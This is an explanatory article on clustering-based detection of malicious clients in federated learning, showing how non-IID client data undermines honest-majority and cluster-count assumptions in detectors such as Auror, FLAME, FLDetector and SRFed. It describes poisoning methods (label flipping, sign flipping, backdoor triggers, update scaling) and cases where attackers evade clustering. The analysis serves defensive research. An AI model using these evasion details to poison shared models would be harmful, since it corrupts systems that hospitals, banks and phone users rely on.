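# How non-IID client data breaks cluster-count and honest-majority assumptions in federated outlier detection

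## What are federated outlier detection and non-IID data?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks. A central server sends the current model to the clients, each client trains it on its own data, and the server merges the results into the next version. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, where the text people type is useful for training a model to predict the next word but sometimes includes passwords. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, list several deployed uses, including next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard and credit rating for small firms at the bank WeBank.

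Because the data never leave the clients, the server cannot check whether a client trained honestly. Federated outlier detection tries to infer this by comparing what the clients send back, and flags as suspect any client whose contribution looks unlike the others. (The term sometimes means training an anomaly detector on federated data, which is a different task.) But an honest client can also look unlike the others because its data differ from theirs. Data are IID, "independent and identically distributed", when every example is drawn independently from the same distribution. When clients' datasets come from different distributions, the data are non-IID, or heterogeneous.

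### One round of federated averaging

McMahan and colleagues proposed federated averaging, which is still the usual starting point. At the beginning of round *t* the server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current model parameters, $w_t$. Client *k* then runs gradient descent on its own examples: it computes which small change to the parameters would reduce the model's error, makes that change, and repeats, often for several passes over its data. It ends with its own version of the model, $w_{t+1}^k$. The difference between this version and the model it received, $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$, is the client's update. The server takes a weighted average of the updates and adds it to the old model:

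$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of training examples that client *k* holds, and *n* is the total over the clients in the round. Three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples get weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. (The original formula averages whole models instead of updates. Since the weights add up to one, the result is the same.)

Work on attacks often doesn't weight clients by dataset size. Zhang and colleagues count every client equally, as does *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025). In the detection literature, "majority" likewise means a majority of clients, not of data.

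In each round, the server receives one long list of numbers from each client. For the small digit-recognition network that McMahan and colleagues used, the list has 1,663,370 entries. The server does not see the images, the labels, how many examples of each class the client has, or whether the client did any training at all. This protects privacy only partly. McMahan and colleagues note that if the inputs are simple word counts and the update is the gradient over all of a client's data, the non-zero entries reveal exactly which words the user typed. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, reduces the leak by letting the server learn only the sum of the updates, but this leaves the server with no individual updates to compare.

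### Two aims an attacker can have

A malicious client can send the server any update. The attacker may have registered fake clients or taken over honest ones. In the worst case that Dou and colleagues consider, the attacker also knows every other client's model and the rule the server uses to combine them. Theorists call malicious clients Byzantine, a term for components that fail arbitrarily.

Untargeted attacks aim to lower the model's overall accuracy. The crudest is sign flipping, in which a malicious client computes an honest gradient, multiplies it by a negative number and sends the result, which pushes the model away from the solution. Label flipping corrupts the training data instead. In the version in *FLTrust* (2020), a malicious client replaces each label *l* with *M* − *l* − 1, where *M* is the number of classes, and then trains as usual. With ten digits, every 0 becomes a 9 and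 every 3 becomes a 6.

Other attackers plant a backdoor, which changes the model's answer only on inputs that carry a trigger the attacker chose. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that reads a stop sign with a particular sticker on it as a speed limit. To plant the backdoor, the malicious client adds the trigger to some of its training images, gives them the wrong label, and trains on them along with clean images. The backdoor hardly changes ordinary test accuracy, so researchers also report the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's answer. One client among a hundred has little weight in an average, but an attacker can compensate by multiplying its update before sending it. The scaling attack in *FLTrust* multiplies the update by the number of clients.

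Some defenses don't try to identify malicious clients. For example, the server can take the median of the clients' values for each parameter, which limits the influence of extreme values. A clustering detector does try to identify malicious clients. It groups the updates by similarity and accepts or rejects clients by group. Its typical error is the false positive, in which the server flags an honest client as malicious.

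### How clients' data differ

A labeled example pairs an input *x* with a label *y*, and a client's data follow some joint distribution P(*x*, *y*). *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (Li, Diao et al., 2021) classifies the differences between clients by which part of this distribution changes.

Under label skew, the class proportions, P(*y*), differ between clients. For example, a hospital that specializes in a few diseases has many records of those diseases and few of others.

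Under feature skew, inputs look different between clients, but the relation between input and label stays the same. For example, two people can write the same digits equally often, one with thin slanted strokes and the other with thick upright ones, but a seven has the same label in either style. Feature skew can also arise when two hospitals treat the same diseases but use different scanners.

Quantity skew means that clients hold different amounts of data, even if the data is of the same kind. For example, a phone whose owner uses an app all day holds far more examples than one whose owner uses it once a week. The differences can be mild. *FLTrust* uses a dataset of motion-sensor readings from 30 people's smartphones, in which the largest client has 409 training examples and the smallest has 281.

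Real client data usually has more than one of these skews. Li and colleagues found both label skew and quantity skew when they treated each user in a log of advertising clicks as a client.

Some kinds of skew do more harm than others. Li and colleagues compared four training algorithms on nine datasets and found the worst accuracy when each client held a single class, while feature skew and quantity skew had little effect on federated averaging. These results concern the accuracy of the averaged model with no attacker present. Feature skew could still harm a detector, because a detector evaluates the individual updates rather than their average.

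### How experiments produce skew

Most researchers do not have data from real federated clients. They divide a public dataset, usually of small images, among simulated clients so they can set the amount of skew.

The oldest way to simulate non-IID clients is to sort the data by class. McMahan and colleagues did this with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They sorted its 60,000 training images by digit, cut them into 200 shards of 300 images, and gave each of 100 clients two shards, so most clients had images of only two digits. They called this division "pathological" and meant it as a stress test. Later versions set the number of classes per client directly.

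Dirichlet sampling lets the experimenter adjust the skew gradually instead of making a hard cut. A Dirichlet distribution generates sets of proportions that add up to one, and its parameter, alpha, controls how even those proportions tend to be. For each class, the experimenter draws one set of proportions and divides that class among the clients accordingly. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five clients and a draw of 0.15, 0.52, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.03, in which the second client gets just over half of the class and the fifth gets almost none. A new draw for the next class favors different clients. In the literature the paper reviews, alpha ranges from 0.01 to 10,000. Values of 0.1 or less give extreme skew, 0.5 is a common middle setting, and values from about 100 upward make the data close to IID.

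The same alpha can mean different amounts of skew in different papers. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2019) draws a class mix for each client rather than a client mix for each class, and gives each client 500 images, so its method produces no quantity skew. It also multiplies alpha by the overall share of each class. With ten equally common classes, an alpha of 0.5 becomes 0.05 per class, which produces a much more skewed population than the 0.5 that Li and colleagues would use.

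A third recipe uses a main-class bias parameter, *q*. *FLTrust* randomly splits the clients into *M* groups, one per class. An example with label *l* goes to group *l* with probability *q* and to each of the other groups with probability (1 − *q*)/(*M* − 1), and then to a random client within the group. With 100 clients, ten digits and *q* = 0.5, an image of a five goes to group 5 half of the time and to any other given group about 5.6% of the time, so roughly half of the images held by clients in group 5 are fives. *FLGuard* (2024) uses the same scheme. This matters for clustering because the clients fall, by construction, into ten groups of ten with the same class mix inside each group. Each group is a candidate honest subgroup, meaning a set of honest clients whose data, and therefore updates, resemble one another more than those of other honest clients.

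The dials turn in opposite directions. A larger alpha means less skew, and a larger *q* means more.

| Setting | Data are IID, or nearly so | Skew is greatest |
|---|---|---|
| Dirichlet parameter, alpha | very large | near 0 |
| Main-class bias, *q*, with *M* classes | 1/*M* | 1 |
| Number of classes per client | all of them | 1 |

Hsu and colleagues show that as the Dirichlet parameter alpha goes to infinity, all clients have the same class mix, and as it goes to zero, each client holds one class. Even specialists can easily get this backwards. The survey *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data* (2021) wrongly states that larger values produce more unbalanced data.

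None of these methods produces feature skew, because they all divide one pool of similar images by label. To create feature skew, Li and colleagues add random noise to the images, at a different strength for each client. A natural partition instead keeps the divisions already in the data. FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, treats each writer as a client, and *FLGuard* uses a version with 62 classes and 3,400 writers. Other experiments give each client data from a different source, such as a separate hospital, or give one client photographs of house numbers and another scanned handwritten digits. Nguyen and colleagues recommend natural partitions where they exist, because a Dirichlet split mainly changes class proportions and can make training look more accurate and stable than it would be in use. However, experimenters can't adjust the amount of skew in a natural partition to measure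 its effect.

### Measuring distance and forming clusters

To judge how similar updates are, the server needs a measure of distance. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two updates, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the updates, so it ignores their lengths. It is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. For example, if an honest update in a two-parameter model is (1, 0), a copy scaled up to (10, 0) is at a Euclidean distance of 9 and a cosine distance of 0. A flipped copy, (−1, 0), is at a distance of 2 by both measures. The scaled copy therefore looks like the outlier by Euclidean distance, but the flipped copy does by cosine distance.

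Clustering algorithms group client updates by the distances between them. They don't use information about which clients are honest, so a cluster is only a set of updates that lie close together by the chosen measure.

k-means takes the updates and a number, *k*. It starts with *k* provisional centers, assigns each update to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of the updates assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The output is *k* groups, and every update belongs to exactly one of them. A person must choose *k* and a way of placing the first centers. The algorithm returns *k* groups whether or not the data contain *k* groups: with *k* = 2 it will cut a single even cloud in half, and it will force three well-separated clouds into two groups. It also has no category for an update that belongs nowhere.

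DBSCAN takes the updates, a radius and a minimum count. An update with at least the minimum count of updates within the radius (itself included) is a core point. Core points within the radius of each other join the same cluster, as do non-core updates within the radius of a core point. All other updates are noise. DBSCAN finds the number of clusters from the data, but the user has to choose the radius and the minimum count. The radius is the density threshold, which sets how close together updates must lie to count as a cluster, and it is the same everywhere. If one set of clients is tightly packed and another is spread out, a radius that suits the first may turn the second into noise, and a radius wide enough for the second may merge the first with its neighbors.

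HDBSCAN, the hierarchical version of DBSCAN, considers every radius instead of a single one. At a very large radius, all updates are in one cluster. As the radius shrinks, clusters break apart and stray updates drop out. A cluster splits in two only if both parts reach a minimum size; otherwise the smaller part drops out. In its standard form, the algorithm then keeps the clusters that persist over the widest range of radii, giving more weight to those with more members, so the output can include both dense and loose clusters, along with noise. The user chooses how many neighbors to use when estimating density and the minimum cluster size, which is a judgment about how few clients can count as a group.

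### Three assumptions

To get from clusters to a verdict on clients, a detector needs a rule, and the rule needs assumptions about the clients. Dou and colleagues state two of them openly. In the early rounds of their method the server clusters the clients' models, for instance with k-means, and trusts the largest cluster, because they believe that most clients are honest and that honest models tend to cluster together. Using k-means adds a third. Written out, the assumptions are these:

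1. Most clients are honest.
2. Honest updates form one cluster.
3. The number of clusters is known.

The honest-majority and cluster-count assumptions are separate, and non-IID data affect them differently. If 80 of 100 clients are honest, they are a majority however skewed their data are. Whether those 80 also form a single cluster depends on how similar their updates are. An operator who sets *k* to 2, with one group for the honest clients and one for the malicious, assumes that they do.

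## How do clustering detectors decide which clients are honest?

### Splitting the clients in two

The simplest rule splits the clients into two groups and treats the smaller one as malicious. *AUROR* (Shen, Tople and Saxena, 2016) presents an early detector that builds on this rule and adds further steps, some of them meant to protect honest clients.

Auror clusters the clients' values for each model parameter separately, rather than clustering whole updates. For each parameter, the server runs k-means with *k* = 2 on the values that the clients sent and measures the distance between the two centers. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the parameter is "indicative", and any cluster with fewer than half of the clients is suspicious. The server ignores the other parameters. It labels a client malicious if the client falls in suspicious clusters for more than half of the indicative parameters,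 then retrains the model without the malicious clients.

Suppose seven of ten clients send values near 0.01 for some parameter and the other three send values near −0.02. The cluster centers are 0.03 apart, which exceeds the threshold of 0.02 that Shen and colleagues set for the MNIST digits, so the server treats the parameter as indicative and marks the three clients as suspicious on it. If the three had sent values near zero, the gap would have been 0.01, and the server would not have used the parameter to identify suspicious clients.

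The vote across parameters protects honest clients that deviate by chance. In one test, Shen and colleagues gave 30 clients 2,000 digit images each and had 30% of them try to make the model read a 7 as an 8. Auror found 64 indicative parameters, all in the network's final layer. Two honest clients landed in the smaller group on three of the 64, far fewer than the half needed to flag them as malicious. But an honest client with a different mix of classes may deviate on many parameters at once, and in every round, so the vote can flag it as malicious.

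This procedure relies on all three assumptions from the end of the last section. The half-of-the-clients test works only if malicious clients are a minority, which Shen and colleagues state as a condition. Setting *k* to 2 fixes the number of clusters. Shen and colleagues also expect the values from most honest clients to follow a similar distribution, so that the honest clients end up on the same side of each split.

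Auror marks clients as suspicious only when the gap between groups exceeds a threshold, so it should flag nobody in a clean round with similar clients. Critics tend to leave out this threshold. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) objects that detectors of this kind always discard the smaller group, and so lose many honest models in a round with no attack. This is too harsh as a description of Auror. However, Shen and colleagues say that the right threshold depends on the distribution of the training data, and the server can't see that data. If honest clients differ by more than the threshold allows, the objection applies to Auror too.

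FLAME uses a majority rule: it accepts a cluster only if that cluster holds more than half of the clients. The method of Dou and colleagues uses a largest-cluster rule in the early rounds, accepting the biggest cluster even if it holds, say, 40% of the clients. The rules differ only when there are three or more clusters, because the bigger of two clusters always holds at least half of the clients.

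### Requiring a majority cluster

FLAME is a defense against backdoors, and clustering is the first of its three stages. The server computes the cosine distance between every pair of clients. It then runs HDBSCAN on these distances with a minimum cluster size of *n*/2 + 1, where *n* is the number of clients. It accepts the clients in the resulting cluster and marks the rest as outliers.

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues chose HDBSCAN for FLAME because it doesn't need a fixed number of clusters. An attacker could exploit a fixed number by planting several different backdoors at once. FLAME treats each poisoned model as a separate outlier, so the server can catch malicious clients even when their models differ from one another. Dou and colleagues report that existing detectors also have trouble with combined attacks, often flagging honest clients when targeted and untargeted attacks run together.

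But the minimum size takes away most of the freedom that HDBSCAN offers. Two separate clusters would need at least

$$2\left(\frac{n}{2} + 1\right) = n + 2$$

clients, and there are only *n*. With 100 clients, each cluster needs 51 members, and two of them would need 102. So FLAME does not find the number of clusters from the data. The number is always one, and the only thing left to find out is who belongs to it.

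As the radius shrinks, FLAME's cluster can lose members but cannot split in two. A tight group of 30 clients with the same kind of data therefore drops out, just as a lone client does. FLAME cannot identify them as a second, smaller group of honest clients.

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues also make it easier to stay in the cluster by estimating density from a single neighbor. A client then needs to be close to only one member of the cluster, not to its center or to most of its members. Honest clients whose updates vary gradually can therefore form a long chain, and a malicious client close to any client in the chain joins the cluster too.

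FLAME's algorithm computes distances between the clients' whole models, although Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues write of angles between updates. They argue that an attacker gains nothing by scaling an update up, since scaling leaves its angle unchanged. This argument fails for whole models, because scaling the update changes the model's angle. For example, if a two-parameter model is at (10, 0) and a client's update is (0, 1), the client's new model, (10, 1), lies about 6 degrees from the old one. If the client multiplies its update by ten, the new model is (10, 10), at 45 degrees. This makes scaled attacks easier to catch, but an honest client with an unusually long update can also look like an outlier, even if the update's direction is ordinary.

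### When no group holds more than half

One of Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues' design goals is that a defense should make no assumption about whether clients' data are IID. But the minimum cluster size works only if the honest clients are a majority and form a single cluster, and the second condition is an assumption about their data.

The version of HDBSCAN that FLAME's appendix describes always selects a majority cluster, so FLAME can't report that it found none. The algorithm starts with each client in its own set and repeatedly merges the closest sets until one set contains everyone. Each set with at least *n*/2 + 1 members is a candidate, and the algorithm picks the candidate with the most even density. The final set contains all *n* clients, so there is always at least one candidate.

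Suppose 100 clients consist of two honest subgroups, of 45 and 35, and 20 malicious clients. None of the three groups has the 51 members needed for a majority. If the two honest subgroups are closest to each other, they join first, and the smallest candidate contains exactly the 80 honest clients, which is the ideal result. But if the malicious clients are closer to the larger honest subgroup than the smaller honest subgroup is, the smallest candidate contains 65 clients, including all 20 malicious ones, and leaves out 35 honest ones. The only other candidate in both cases contains all 100 clients. The outcome therefore depends on which groups are closest to each other, even though 80% of the clients are honest.

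The appendix follows a widely used Python implementation of HDBSCAN, which by default does not return a single cluster covering the whole dataset. With a minimum cluster size of *n*/2 + 1, no other cluster can form, so the program labels every client as noise unless the user switches on a separate option that allows the single cluster FLAME needs. FLAME's published algorithm has no step for a round in which every client is noise. It divides the sum of the accepted models by their number, which would be zero. An implementer must then decide whether to skip the round or accept every client, which would benefit an attacker.

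### Clipping and noise as a second line

FLAME's clustering stage was not meant to catch every malicious client, which is a fair reply to some of these objections. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues concede that an attacker who controls both the direction and the length of an update can make it as hard to detect as they like. They use clustering to remove the models whose directions differ most from the rest, since these do the most damage, and leave the remaining models to two further stages.

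The server first clips the accepted models. It measures how far each client's model has moved from the old global model and takes the median of these distances, $S_t$, over all clients, including those it has just rejected. If an accepted model has moved further than $S_t$, the server shortens its update to that length. Then it averages the clipped models and adds random noise to every parameter. The noise has a standard deviation of $0.001 S_t$ for images and text and $0.01 S_t$ for network traffic. Clipping also depends on an honest majority, because the median is sure to fall within the range of honest distances only if more than half of the clients are honest.

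How much protection the noise gives is less clear than FLAME's theorem suggests. The proof uses ideas from differential privacy, which limits how much a change in the training data can alter the probability of any result. The limit is a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ plus a small constant, so a small $\varepsilon$ gives a strong guarantee. For images, Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 3,705. A factor of $e^{3705}$ rules out practically nothing, so the evidence for FLAME has to come from its experiments.

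In FLAME's experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, some malicious models got past the clustering stage, but the finished model never gave the attacker's answer. A cruder combination of k-means, a fixed clipping length and a fixed amount of noise let the backdoor succeed 51.9% of the time and reached only 60.24% accuracy on ordinary images, against 89.87% for FLAME. This comparison changes all three stages at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the clustering rule. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues also tested FLAME without malicious clients, on traffic from six types of household device. It needed 1.67 extra rounds on average, and four at most, to come within 1% of the accuracy reached without a defense.

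A malicious client that gets past FLAME's clustering stage may do little harm, because the server then applies clipping and noise to the models it has accepted. These later steps don't help an honest client whose model was rejected. Overall accuracy close to that of the undefended system doesn't show that honest clients were unharmed, since it can hide a loss for a small group.

### Comparing each client with its own past

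The detectors described so far compare clients with one another, which causes trouble when the clients' data differ. *FLDetector* (2022) makes a more promising comparison, between each client's update and the server's prediction of it from that client's earlier updates. The server treats a client as suspicious when its updates repeatedly differ from the predictions. The idea is that an honest client's updates follow from its data and the current model, while an attacker's updates are inconsistent from one round to the next.

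For client *k* in round *t*, the prediction is

$$\hat g_k^{\,t} = g_k^{\,t-1} + \hat H_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

Here $g_k^{\,t-1}$ is the client's previous update, which in this method is a gradient, and $w_t - w_{t-1}$ is the change in the global model since then. The matrix $\hat H_t$ estimates curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the model moves. The server computes it with L-BFGS, a standard technique that infers curvature from past changes in the model and the gradients.

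Suppose a model has a single parameter, a client's last gradient was 4, the curvature estimate is 2 and the model has moved by −0.5. The server then predicts a gradient of 4 + 2 × (−0.5) = 3. If the client sends 3.1, the mismatch is only 0.1, but if it flips the sign and sends −3, the mismatch is 6.

The server divides each mismatch by the total over all clients and averages the result over recent rounds, which gives every client one suspicion score. It then clusters these scores. It first applies the gap statistic, which tests whether the scores are more tightly grouped than evenly spread scores would be. If the test finds one group, the server flags nobody. If it finds more than one, the server runs k-means with *k* = 2, regardless of how many groups the test found. It labels the group with the higher average score as malicious, removes it and restarts training.

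With this approach, the server need not remove any honest client in a round without an attack, and it doesn't treat a client with rare data as suspect merely because its updates point in an unusual direction. The rule *FLDetector* uses to name the malicious group doesn't count clients either, so it could remove the larger group. This doesn't mean the method tolerates a malicious majority, because such a majority would dominate the combined updates from which the server estimates curvature. In the default experiments, 28% of clients are malicious.

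The method still assumes that clients are alike, because the server uses one curvature estimate, $\hat H_t$, for all of them, although curvature depends on the data. Suppose the client whose last gradient was 4 has data with a true curvature of 5 instead of 2. It honestly sends 4 + 5 × (−0.5) = 1.5, but the server predicts 3 and records a mismatch of 1.5. If a whole subgroup of honest clients has data like this, its scores will be higher than those of the other honest clients in every round. The gap statistic may then correctly find two groups of scores, and the server will permanently remove the honest subgroup.

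The theorem in *FLDetector* that supports the scores assumes IID data. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024), which proposes a rival method, found that FLDetector often failed to identify the malicious clients and attributed this to non-IID data.

### Dropping the loosest cluster

Newer detectors aim explicitly at non-IID data, but this doesn't mean that they have given up the old assumptions. Lu (2026), in *SRFed*, describes a system in which clients encrypt their models before sending them. The server can't read the models, but the encryption lets it calculate one number per layer, which is the length of the client's layer along the direction of the same layer in the global model:

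$$V_k^{(l)} = \frac{\langle W_k^{(l)},\, W^{(l)} \rangle}{\lVert W^{(l)} \rVert}$$

A network with four layers thus becomes a list of four numbers. Two clients whose layers differ only in directions orthogonal to the global model get identical numbers, so no clustering algorithm can tell them apart.

The server runs k-means on these short lists with a chosen number of clusters, *K*. It drops the cluster whose members have the lowest average cosine similarity to their cluster's center and accepts the other *K* − 1. Several honest subgroups can therefore survive together, which neither Auror nor FLAME allows. But the server drops one cluster in every round, even when there is no attack. The number of honest clients this removes depends on *K*, which Lu doesn't list among the experimental settings. With the 20 clients in those experiments, if the clusters were equal in size, the server would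 drop ten clients at *K* = 2 and two at *K* = 10.

Lu justifies the detector by assuming that malicious and honest models move apart "due to divergent training objectives", and that the distance between them tends to grow as training goes on. Lu expresses this as an equation in which the malicious gradients add up to the honest gradients plus an error term. Any two sets of clients satisfy this equation, including two honest hospitals with different patients, because the error term can be whatever makes it true. To justify the detector, Lu would have to assume that malicious clients differ from honest ones by more than honest ones differ among themselves, but the premise does not include this.

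The robustness theorem includes the familiar condition "provided that most clients are benign", but its proof doesn't use it. The proof instead assumes that malicious models form their own cluster and scatter more widely around its center than honest models do around theirs. This assumption fits one of the attacks Lu tests, in which malicious clients add random noise to their parameters, but not malicious clients that agree to send the same update, since their average similarity would be 1. Honest models can also be the more scattered ones. Lu writes that a competing defense, Biscotti, fails for this reason, because honest models spread out under non-IID data and the defense may wrongly eliminate them.

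The majority condition may matter less in practice than in the theorem. Lu also tested SRFed with half of the clients malicious, which violates the condition. On digits split with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.2, the model still recognized 70% of the images in the class under attack, while with the competing defenses it recognized almost none. This result fits a rule based on how loose a cluster is rather than how many members it has.

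### The rules compared

The last column of the table gives the share of clients that must be honest under each method's stated conditions. None of these conditions limits how much honest clients may differ from one another.

| Detector | What the server clusters | Number of clusters | Which clients it accepts | Honest share required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auror | Values of one parameter at a time | Two per parameter | Those outside the smaller group on at least half of the indicative parameters | More than half |
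| FLAME | Whole models, by pairwise cosine distance | Always one, plus outliers | Members of the cluster with at least *n*/2 + 1 clients | More than half |
| *FLDetector* | Suspicion scores from several rounds | One or two, after the gap statistic | Everyone if there is one group, otherwise the group with the lower average score | None in the naming rule; 72% in the default experiments |
| SRFed | One number per layer for each client | *K*, chosen in advance | Members of all clusters except the loosest | More than half in the theorem; half in the hardest experiments |

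## Why does heterogeneous data split honest clients into several clusters?

A client's update is an average over its own examples, so two honest clients with different examples send different updates even if both follow the training procedure exactly. The gradient determines how large the difference is and which parameters it affects.

### Label skew in the output layer

In a neural network that sorts inputs into *M* classes, the last layer usually computes one score per class, $q_c = W_c \cdot z + b_c$. Here *z* stands for the features, which are the numbers that the earlier layers compute from the input. $W_c$ is a list of weights, and the bias $b_c$ is a constant that raises or lowers the score of class *c* for every input alike. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

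$$p_c = \frac{e^{q_c}}{\sum_j e^{q_j}}$$

The usual measure of error is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. For a single example, its derivative with respect to $b_c$ is $p_c - 1$ if *c* is the correct class and $p_c$ if it isn't. Averaging over all the examples of client *k* gives

$$\frac{\partial L_k}{\partial b_c} = \bar p_{k,c} - s_{k,c}$$

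where $\bar p_{k,c}$ is the mean probability that the model gives to class *c* on the client's data, and $s_{k,c}$ is the class's share of that data. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, so the bias rises for classes that are more common in the client's data than the model predicts, and falls for the rest.

A freshly initialized model gives every class roughly the same probability. The bias gradient then depends only on the client's class shares, so a server that receives the gradient can work out those shares. *Federated Mixture of Experts* (2021) discusses this as a privacy risk. Chen and Vikalo (2023) apply the same relation in *Heterogeneity-Guided Client Sampling*, where the server uses the bias updates to estimate how balanced each client's data are and picks clients with balanced data more often.

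Suppose there are four classes and the model gives each a probability of 0.25. One honest client holds classes 1 and 2 in equal parts, and another holds classes 3 and 4. A malicious client has the same images as the first but relabels class 1 as class 2, so all its training labels are 2.

| Client | Class shares in training | Bias gradient | Cosine with the first client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, classes 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | (−0.25, −0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 1 |
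| Honest, classes 3 and 4 | (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25, −0.25, −0.25) | −1 |
| Malicious, relabels 1 as 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.25, −0.75, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.58 |

The two honest clients have opposite gradients, while the malicious client's gradient is fairly close to that of the first honest client. The malicious client is also closer by Euclidean distance, at 0.71 from the first honest client, compared with 1 for the second honest client. Relabeling can therefore produce the unfavorable case from the earlier example with honest subgroups of 45 and 35, if the malicious clients have the same images as the larger subgroup.

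The malicious client agrees with its honest peers about classes 3 and 4, which the attack doesn't involve. *FL-Defender* (2022) gives such agreement as one reason relabeling is hard to spot. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (2022) argues for looking only at the parameters of the two classes involved. In the example, this lowers the malicious client's similarity to the first client from 0.58 to 0.45, but the second honest client's stays at −1.

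### Label skew in the whole update

The example covers one layer at one moment. In the digit-recognition network of McMahan and colleagues, only ten of the 1,663,370 parameters are output biases. But label skew affects the other parameters in a similar way, as Bao and He (2022) show in *BOBA*. Let $\gamma_c$ be the expected gradient, over all parameters, on examples of class *c*. If clients differ only in their class proportions, the expected gradient of client *k* is

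$$\mathbb{E}[g_k] = \sum_c s_{k,c}\,\gamma_c$$

Every honest client's expected gradient is thus a weighted average of the same *M* class gradients. The possible averages fill a simplex, a shape with *M* corners, which is a triangle for three classes and a tetrahedron for four. A client sits at a corner if it has a single class and in the center if it has equal shares of every class. The two honest clients in the example sit at the midpoints of opposite edges of a tetrahedron. A ten-class simplex has nine dimensions, and Bao and He found that the variation in honest gradients on MNIST was concentrated in about nine directions.

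A client's gradient differs from its expected gradient because the client has only a finite sample of data. Bao and He call this sampling error the inner deviation, and call the distance between the client's expected gradient and the average over all honest clients the outer deviation. With IID data the outer deviation is zero, so honest gradients scatter around a single center. With label skew it isn't zero. More data per client shrinks only the inner deviation, which makes each honest subgroup tighter and the gaps between subgroups clearer.

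Label skew probably doesn't affect all layers equally. *Mechanistic Evidence for Preserved-but-Misaligned Representations in Non-IID FedAvg* (2025) cites an argument from work on FedRS, an earlier training method, that missing or rare classes disturb the last layer more than the layers below it. Relabeling attacks are also easiest to see in the last layer, as in Auror's digit test. A detector that concentrates on that layer therefore picks up both the attack and honest label skew more strongly.

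*Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (2024) derives that the gradient of the output weights $W_c$ on one example is the gradient of the bias $b_c$ multiplied by the features $z$. The malicious client in the example has the same bias gradient as an honest client that holds only class 2, but its weight gradient is different because it contains the features of class 1 images.

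### Feature skew

Label skew changes only the shares $s_{k,c}$ in the formula for the expected gradient. Feature skew changes the distribution of inputs within each class, which *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) denotes P(*x* | *y*), so the class gradients $\gamma_c$ differ between clients.

The simplest case is logistic regression, the two-class version of the softmax classifier. It has one list of weights, *w*, and one bias, *b*, and predicts class 1 with probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)})$. With labels of 0 and 1, the weight gradient is the mean of $(p - y)\,x$ and the bias gradient is the mean of $p - y$. If all the parameters start at zero, *p* is 0.5 for every input. For a client with equal numbers of both classes, the bias gradient is then zero and the weight gradient is

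$$\frac{\partial L_k}{\partial w} = -\tfrac{1}{4}\,(\mu_{k,1} - \mu_{k,0})$$

where $\mu_{k,1}$ and $\mu_{k,0}$ are the average inputs of the two classes. The weight gradient lies along the line that separates the class averages.

Suppose one client's inputs lie at (1, 0) for class 1 and (−1, 0) for class 0, and another's lie at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their weight gradients are (−0.5, 0) and (0, −0.5), which are perpendicular, while their bias gradients are both zero. Feature skew therefore appears in the weights, whereas label skew in the four-class example appeared in the biases. A model with weights (1, 1) and no bias classifies both datasets perfectly, so the two clients don't disagree about the task.

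A third, malicious client could have the same inputs as the first but label them all class 1. Its weight gradient would be zero, because its inputs cancel out, and its bias gradient would be −0.5. With the two weights listed before the bias, the three clients would send (−0.5, 0, 0), (0, −0.5, 0) and (0, 0, −0.5). These gradients are at right angles to each other and equally far apart, so a detector can't tell from distances alone which client is malicious. A detector that compared only the biases would find the malicious client, but it would also separate the honest clients in the four-class example.

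### Local steps and dataset size

In federated averaging, clients take many training steps before they send an update. All clients compute their first gradient on the same model, but from the second step on, each uses its own version. A client that holds only classes 1 and 2 lowers the biases of classes 3 and 4 at every step. It has no examples of those classes to raise the biases again, so they keep falling until the model hardly ever predicts those classes on the client's data.

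Chen and Vikalo derive a formula for the expected change in a bias after *R* passes over the local data with learning rate $\eta$:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta b_{k,c}] = \eta R \left( s_{k,c} \sum_j e_j - e_c \right)$$

Here $e_c$ is the average probability that the model wrongly gives to class *c* on examples of other classes. In an untrained model it is 1/*M*, and the formula becomes $\eta R\,(s_{k,c} - 1/M)$. By this formula, the gap between two clients with different class shares would be ten times as large after ten passes as after one. The actual growth is smaller because the formula holds the errors $e_c$ fixed, while they shrink as the client trains. They also shrink from round to round as the shared model improves, so the bias updates get smaller.

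Local steps can change the angle between client updates as well as the distance. Suppose two clients start with two parameters at 0. Both have the lowest error with the first parameter at 1, but one needs the second at 1 and the other needs it at −1. The error is ten times as steep in the shared parameter, so each step covers half of the remaining distance there and only 5% in the disputed one. After one step the updates are (0.5, 0.05) and (0.5, −0.05), with a cosine of 0.98. After 20 steps they are about (1, 0.64) and (1, −0.64), and the cosine has dropped to 0.42, because the disputed parameter keeps changing after the shared one has nearly stopped. If the disputed parameter were the steep one, the distance would still grow but the angle would narrow.

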